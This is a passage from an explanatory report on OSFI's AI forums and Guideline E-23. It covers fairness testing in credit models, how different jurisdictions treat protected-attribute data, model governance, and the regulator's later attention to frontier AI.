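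Suppose women with short work histories repay as reliably as men with long ones. A simple statistical model without data on applicants' sex assigns the same risk to every short history, and so overestimates the risk of lending to these women. Kelley and colleagues found a different cause in machine learning models, where the training procedure selected and constructed the other inputs differently when gender was left out.

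They also tested several remedies. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data reduced discrimination, as did taking gender into account when choosing the model's settings, but these remedies also reduced accuracy and profit by varying amounts. Estimating each applicant's gender from other information reduced discrimination further, with almost no loss of accuracy. A lender that isn't allowed to ask about gender could use such estimates, but some would be wrong, and customers may not like a bank guessing their gender.

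The study covers one attribute and one lender's data, so the results may not hold for ethnicity or for mortgages. Still, it gives lenders good reason to measure outcomes before assuming that a blind model is fair. There is a stronger case for giving these attributes to a model's testers than to the model itself, because testers can find a gap in outcomes without anyone's ethnicity affecting their loan.

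### Individual fairness, group fairness and intended differences

A lender that has the data needed to test for fairness must still decide which kind to test for. Individual fairness means treating similar people alike, and group fairness means parity between groups, for example in approval rates. According to OSFI's report, a lender generally cannot optimise both at once.

Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in group A have a credit score of at least 600, but only 40 of 100 in group B do. If the lender uses 600 as the cut-off for everyone, people with the same score get the same answer, but it approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. To approve half of each group, it might need a cut-off of 620 for group A and 580 for group B. It would then refuse someone in group A with a score of 610 and approve someone in group B with 590. The lender can use the same cut-off for everyone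 and approve the same share of each group only if the two groups have similar scores.

This assumes that a score of 600 means the same risk in both groups, which may be false. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes an audit that compared a large American online lender's profit on loans to different groups. If a lender earns more from one group's loans, it may be charging those borrowers more than their risk justifies. The audit found that the lender's risk estimates were miscalibrated, meaning they did not match borrowers' actual risk. Including race and gender in the model could correct this, but would violate fair lending law. Without them, a lender in that position can't be equally accurate for every group.

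Some models are meant to treat customers differently. Insurers charge drivers with poor records more, and a pricing model that failed to do so would be useless to them. Such a model is biased in a technical sense, but that is not necessarily bad. However, the line between pricing risk and treating people unfairly is not always clear. OSFI's report notes that insurers in some provinces can charge young men more for car insurance, although people do not choose their age or sex the way they choose how to drive.

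Whether data should be used also depends on the purpose of the decision. Travel history may help a bank spot a stolen card, but using it to judge creditworthiness could penalise people for trips that have nothing to do with repaying a loan. The report therefore recommends choosing fairness measures to suit the context and monitoring them much as institutions monitor a model's performance. It warns that older models may never have been checked this way. Employees can also introduce bias by overriding a model's results, so a lender should test its final decisions as well as the model's recommendations.

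### What the law allows

An endnote in OSFI's report compares four jurisdictions:

- Singapore allows institutions to collect gender data and use them in AI models.
- The European Union (EU) allows them to collect gender data, but not to use gender as an input in models for individual lending decisions.
- The United States prohibits both collection and use.
- Canada does not explicitly prohibit collecting and using protected attributes to assess bias.

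The endnote cites no source for this comparison, but the first three entries closely match the regimes that Ovchinnikov describes in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022), which summarizes the study with Kelley. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) also gives Singapore, the EU and the United States as examples of the three regimes. The endnote doesn't mention that Kelley and colleagues studied only non-mortgage lending.

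The omission makes its statement about the United States too broad. In *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, generally bars lenders from asking about race, religion, national origin or sex. But its *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask for the ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age of anyone who applies for a loan to buy or refinance their main home. If an applicant declines to answer, the lender notes their ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from their appearance or surname. Some lenders must collect similar data about the owners of small businesses, and any lender that meets certain conditions may ask about protected attributes to test itself for discrimination.

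American home lenders have had to collect data on protected attributes since 1977, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Government Monitoring Information Requirements Under the HMDA and the ECOA*. They record these attributes for monitoring but may not base decisions on them. The forum did not explore this compromise, with which American lenders have nearly fifty years of experience.

The United States has meanwhile weakened the legal pressure to act on what such data show. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for the unequal effects of an apparently neutral practice, such as the postcode rule above (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reported in October that the National Urban League and an association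 of community developers in Massachusetts had sued to challenge the change.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows developers and users of AI systems to process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, companies must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the regulation does not require anyone to look for bias.

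Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, however, lenders may assess creditworthiness only from information about a person's finances, which excludes health data and social media posts, according to Digital Policy Alert. A European lender may therefore be able to use data on ethnicity when checking a model but not when deciding whether to lend.

The endnote's wording on Canada does not amount to permission. A Canadian bank would still need its customers' consent to collect the data, and it might hesitate to ask about ethnicity without clear support from regulators. OSFI can't provide that support alone, because fairness is at the edge of its mandate and privacy and human rights law largely determines what banks may ask customers.

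### Consent drift and recourse

Participants coined the term "consent drift" for cases in which customers agree to one use of their data and an institution later uses it for another. For instance, a customer might let a bank analyse card payments to detect fraud, and the bank might later use them to set credit limits. Participants concluded that institutions need to manage consent continuously and write short, readable terms. Even so, customers can't easily foresee what harmless-looking data might reveal when combined with other data. Online forms can make this worse because there is often nobody to ask.

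Consent drift is also a reason to be wary of collecting protected attributes. A bank that asks for a customer's religion to test its models might later use it in marketing. Replacing names with codes only partly protects customers, since someone may be able to identify them by combining the records with other datasets. The EU's requirement to delete the data deals with the problem more directly, but a bank would have to collect the data again for its next test.

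Customers also need a way to challenge decisions. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who spoke on ethics, counted the right to do so among the values that technology should not subvert. Participants wanted this recourse to be efficient and effective, but the report doesn't specify who should review a decision or how quickly. By contrast, the EU's consumer credit directive lets consumers demand human intervention when a credit assessment involves automated processing, according to the European Parliament.

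An appeal can correct a mistake in one person's file, but it is a poor way to find discrimination. In the postcode example, all 70 rejected applicants in group B could appeal, and an employee could correctly tell each one that the lender does not serve their area. Unless the lender recorded every applicant's group, it would not know that it had approved 30 per cent of group B and 80 per cent of the other group.

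## Whether existing model risk rules suffice, and what OSFI did next

Banks had procedures for approving models long before they used AI. Under the governance theme, forum participants asked whether those procedures were sufficient for AI models. They also asked what good AI model governance is, what makes it hard to put in place, and which tools and practices help.

Participants broadly agreed that institutions should extend their existing frameworks instead of developing separate AI procedures. According to OSFI's report on the forum, the Bank of England had reached the same view through its own forum. AI models pose many of the same risks as older ones. Whether a bank scores loan applicants with a points table or a neural network, someone has to check the data, test the results and approve the model. A separate framework would also require every institution to decide which of its models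 count as AI. That could be difficult, since the firms OSFI surveyed in 2019 disagreed about whether a chatbot was a model at all.

Participants still wanted changes to how institutions rate models and who reviews them. They also recognised that governance can become a box-ticking exercise, in which staff complete every form regardless of the model's risk.

### Ratings and inventories

Banks rate their models by risk so they can check the riskiest ones most thoroughly. The ratings generally depend on factors such as the money at stake and the model's complexity. Participants thought ratings for AI models should also reflect the effect on customers.

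Suppose a bank uses one model to value a $10 billion bond portfolio and another to decide 20,000 applications a year for loans of $1,000. The loans total at most $20 million a year, so a risk rating based on dollar amounts would put the loan model far below the bond model, and validators might rarely review it. But a fault in the loan model could lead the bank to wrongly refuse thousands of people. Participants justified including customer impact in the rating on the grounds that harming customers could damage the bank's reputation. OSFI had used the same prudential reasoning in 2020 to explain its interest in fairness.

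Institutions with mature governance also keep an inventory of their models and could expand it to cover all AI models. A more sophisticated inventory records how models depend on each other. If a fraud model's score is an input to a credit model, a change to the fraud model may alter loan decisions, so the credit team needs to know about it. The inventory could also show which models a bank uses only to explain other models.

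### Reviewers, skills and open-source code

Model review committees traditionally consist of senior people from the teams that develop, validate and use the models. Participants questioned whether this was enough for AI. The report gives an example of a wider committee that also includes specialists in law, compliance, ethics, cyber security and data. Some participants wanted the governance process to specify who is accountable for ethical issues. Clear accountability matters more as the committee grows, because a lawyer and a data scientist may each assume the other has checked a model for discrimination.

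Institutions can organise this work in different ways. In a survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, 35 per cent of financial institutions worldwide had a central team of AI specialists. A smaller institution with low-risk uses might leave accountability with the business unit that uses the tool.

A wider committee does not solve the shortage of people who can examine an AI model in detail. When institutions manage to hire AI experts, they often assign them to development, so the validators and auditors who are supposed to challenge the developers may know less about AI. Participants suggested rotating staff between these functions, and some institutions were training employees in AI, including the relevant law. Until validators learn more about AI, they may catch few errors, even with an existing framework that looks sound on paper.

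Participants disagreed about whether validators should join a project from the start. Early involvement can reveal problems before developers spend months on a flawed design, but validators who helped choose a design may be reluctant to criticise it later. OSFI's *Draft Guideline E-23*, published for consultation in November 2023, left room for a compromise by requiring validation to be independent of development while allowing reviewers to advise developers on whether a model suited its purpose.

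Open-source code raised a similar question about who should check it. Supporters pointed out that anyone can inspect the code and many users review it, but an institution that uses it has no contract with a supplier, so it alone must make sure the code is sound. Participants agreed that the amount of review should depend on how the code is used. A bank might use an open-source library without rigorous review in a tool that sorts internal documents, but it should have the code in its credit model independently reviewed.

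### The Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The federal government already had a tool for this, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which Benoit Deshaies of the Treasury Board Secretariat described to the forum. Federal departments must use it to assess automated decisions. It scores a system's potential impact on the people it affects, and a higher impact level brings stricter governance requirements. A system that helps decide who receives a benefit, for example, would need many more safeguards than one that routes general enquiries.

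The forum listed factors for explainability but set no thresholds for them. A shared scoring method like this one would make banks' ratings easier to compare.

The tool's weakness is that departments assess themselves, and only some systems get peer review. A team that wants to launch quickly has a reason to underestimate its system's impact. Banks have the same incentive when they rate their own models. OSFI's draft guideline addressed this by having validators consider the rating and approvers confirm it.

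### What participants asked of regulators

Participants thought principles would outlast detailed rules as AI changed. They also wanted clarity about what institutions may do, so they asked for non-binding advice on best practices.

OSFI's *How financial regulators can keep pace with AI innovation*, an article on this part of the forum, also lists consistency and proportionality among the features participants wanted. Consistency mattered most between federal and provincial regulators, since an institution may answer to both. Proportionality would mean expecting less of a small firm with a few simple models than of a large bank, although small firms may depend more on outside suppliers. Participants proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new ideas with the regulator's involvement, and a platform where institutions could keep discussing AI.

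Regulators at the forum also favoured harmonised rules. They noted that provincial regulators are smaller and sometimes rely on the larger federal ones.

Quebec's later rules show that harmonisation has only partly succeeded. In June 2025 its financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, issued a model risk guideline that Mondaq's *Model risk governance for financial institutions* describes as largely aligned with E-23. But it also drafted a separate guideline on the use of AI, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions imposes risk management requirements*. Forum participants had preferred to avoid separate AI procedures, and institutions operating in Quebec and elsewhere may now have to follow both approaches.

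### How E-23 changed

OSFI's revision of Guideline E-23 took much longer than it had planned in its letter of May 2022.

| Step | Planned in May 2022 | Planned in November 2023 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation opens | March 2023 | – | 20 November 2023 |
| Final text | End of 2023 | – | 11 September 2025 |
| Guideline takes effect | June 2024 | 1 July 2025 | 1 May 2027 |

The guideline will take effect almost three years later than OSFI first intended, partly because OSFI gave the industry more time to prepare. According to OSFI's *Guideline E-23* letter, which accompanied the final text, respondents to the 2023 draft thought twelve months was too short and asked for three years. OSFI gave them a little under 20 months.

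OSFI also dropped federally regulated pension plans, which both the 2022 letter and the draft had covered. It said that its mandate for supervising them is different and that they have other industry guidance on managing risk. The final guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and small banks.

The guideline's principles are the same for every kind of model, and OSFI's *Backgrounder* adds that the guideline prohibits no particular modelling approach. A bank may therefore use an opaque model for credit decisions if it manages the risk. OSFI has not adopted Cynthia Rudin's position that banks should first have to rule out an equally accurate interpretable model.

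Many of the comments on the draft were about how these principles would work in practice:

- **Generative AI.** Respondents asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of tools such as ChatGPT, for instance to summarise documents, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left the rating to each institution. The same language model could have a low rating for summarising internal memos and a high one for answering questions about mortgages.
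- **Inventories.** Only models that carry risk for the institution have to be in its inventory and go through the full governance process.
- **Self-learning models.** Some models keep adjusting themselves, so a bank can't approve every change. Each institution has to set criteria for when such a model has changed materially. A bank might, for example, require a new review if a fraud model's error rate moves by more than two percentage points.
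- **Outside suppliers.** OSFI refused a grace period in which institutions could install a supplier's update first and validate it later, though they may allow limited uses as exceptions. It also made no allowance for suppliers that won't share documentation.

The last point is demanding for a small bank with little power over a large technology company, but it may also help such a bank. Some forum participants thought suppliers would agree only if every institution made the same demand, and from May 2027 every institution OSFI supervises will have a similar reason to make it.

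### Evidence of the forum's influence

The table below compares the forum's report with the three E-23 documents. The entries for the final text draw on OSFI's accompanying letter and Mondaq. Italics in the last two columns mark points missing from the 2022 letter.

| Subject | Letter, May 2022 | Forum report, April 2023 | Draft, November 2023 | Final text, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All federally regulated institutions and pension plans; more types of model | Extend existing frameworks to AI | As in the letter | *Pension plans dropped* |
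| Explainability | Levels to depend on use, audience and risk | Level depends on four factors; participants divided on opaque models | Validators assess explanations of how a model produces its results | More guidance for each stage of a model's life |
| Data and bias | Origins and variety of data; types of bias | Also synthetic data, free text and protected attributes | Bias "understood and managed"; *checks on synthetic data; warning about unstructured data* | Accuracy, origins, representativeness and timeliness of data count towards model risk |
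| Third parties | Opacity and dependence | Similar standards for bought and in-house models; review of open-source code | Oversight and documentation; *validation of third-party libraries* | Validation according to risk; *no grace period for updates* |
| Multidisciplinary governance | Legal and compliance staff involved | Also ethics, cyber security and data specialists | Legal, compliance and data staff among those consulted | Explicit expectations |

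Most of the forum's main themes were already in OSFI's letter, so the details that first appear in the draft are better evidence of the forum's influence. Unlike the letter, the draft mentioned synthetic data and third-party software libraries, listed customer impact among the factors in a model's risk rating, and recorded in its inventory which models feed into others. Forum participants had discussed synthetic data, open-source libraries, customer impact and the links between models.

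Other explanations are possible. OSFI invited comments on its letter in 2022, and respondents may have raised the same points. In its news release on the draft, OSFI credits that consultation and does not mention the forum. The ideas were also not unique to the forum, since any experienced validator might suggest checking the software libraries a model depends on.

OSFI's handling of explainability is the clearest sign that the forum's direct influence was limited. Participants debated the topic at length, and OSFI had promised in its letter to set out the dimensions of explainability and the levels it expected. But the draft, published seven months after the forum's report, mentioned explainability only briefly. OSFI added more guidance to the final text after respondents to the draft asked for it. Some of those respondents may have attended the forum, but OSFI does not name them in its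 letter.

OSFI does credit the forum in *The key to keeping financial industry AI safe and effective*, part of a series on the forum, which states the aim of applying the forum's lessons to "regulatory research and activities". But the draft guideline doesn't cite the forum, though it cites the 2020 discussion paper for its definition of AI. The letter with the final text credits stakeholder feedback. The disclaimer in the forum's report may have given OSFI a reason not to cite the report. On this evidence, the forum probably helped OSFI's staff think through some practical details, but the documents don't show that it changed E-23.

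### Bill C-27

Forum participants also expected a general law on AI. Bill C-27, then before Parliament, included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which OSFI's report on the forum cited as a reason to consider a model's effect on customers. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Norton Rose Fulbright writes that E-23 fills gaps left by the stalled act, though it can fill only some of them. E-23 applies to the institutions OSFI supervises and mainly addresses risks to those institutions, so it gives no new rights to borrowers who are refused loans. The forum had left several questions about fairness and disclosure partly to future legislation. Because the bill did not pass, Canadian institutions still have to answer many of them under older privacy and human rights laws.

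### After the first forum

In September 2024 OSFI and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) published the *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report*, which included the results of a voluntary questionnaire on AI. About 30 per cent of financial institutions had used AI in 2019 and about 50 per cent in 2023, and 70 per cent expected to use it by 2026. Many were waiting to fully commit to AI-related actions until they had the final E-23, which took another year, and Bill C-27, which never became law.

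The two agencies also wrote that institutions had received the forum's EDGE principles well, but that the principles "may not have sufficiently addressed difficult practical challenges and trade-offs". This criticism is fair because the principles don't indicate, for example, whether testing for bias or protecting privacy should come first. OSFI planned a second forum to develop more specific best practices.

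FIFAI II held its four workshops between May and November 2025, with more than 170 participants. The federal finance department, the central bank, FCAC and the financial intelligence agency joined as partners. The first forum had concentrated on risks from institutions' own use of AI, and the second added outside threats, such as criminals who use AI to imitate a customer's voice, and risks to the financial system as a whole. Participants also worried about adopting AI too slowly, and one said the biggest risk was "not doing enough."

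The final report, which OSFI published on 23 March 2026, presents a framework called AGILE: awareness, guardrails, innovation, learning and ecosystem resiliency. It keeps EDGE as the foundation for responsible adoption. Participants thought Canadian institutions generally followed the EDGE principles. To support this view, the report cites a ranking that put Canada's five largest banks and two of its insurers among the world's top 15 for transparency about responsible AI. The ranking is better evidence of what institutions disclose than of whether their models produce fair outcomes.

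The second forum also found that the request for consistent rules had still not been met. Financial regulation in Canada spans 14 jurisdictions, and participants feared that uncertainty about compliance could discourage investment in AI. The forum's report, like its predecessor, is not regulatory guidance.

By 2026 OSFI was paying more attention to the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI. In April it emailed bank technology chiefs a warning about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026), which was published after the email's release under access-to-information rules. OSFI's 8 October risk update focused on frontier AI (OSFI, 2026). According to *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the update describes how these models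 can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, and calls for stronger governance, controls and testing.

Chouiekh (2026) had reported a day earlier, in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*, that OSFI was also considering new minimum standards for banks because of frontier models and autonomous agents. AI agents can take a series of actions without a person approving each one, which makes an approval process built around individual models harder to apply. Minimum standards could give banks the clarity that participants in the first forum wanted, but might be more prescriptive than those participants would have liked.
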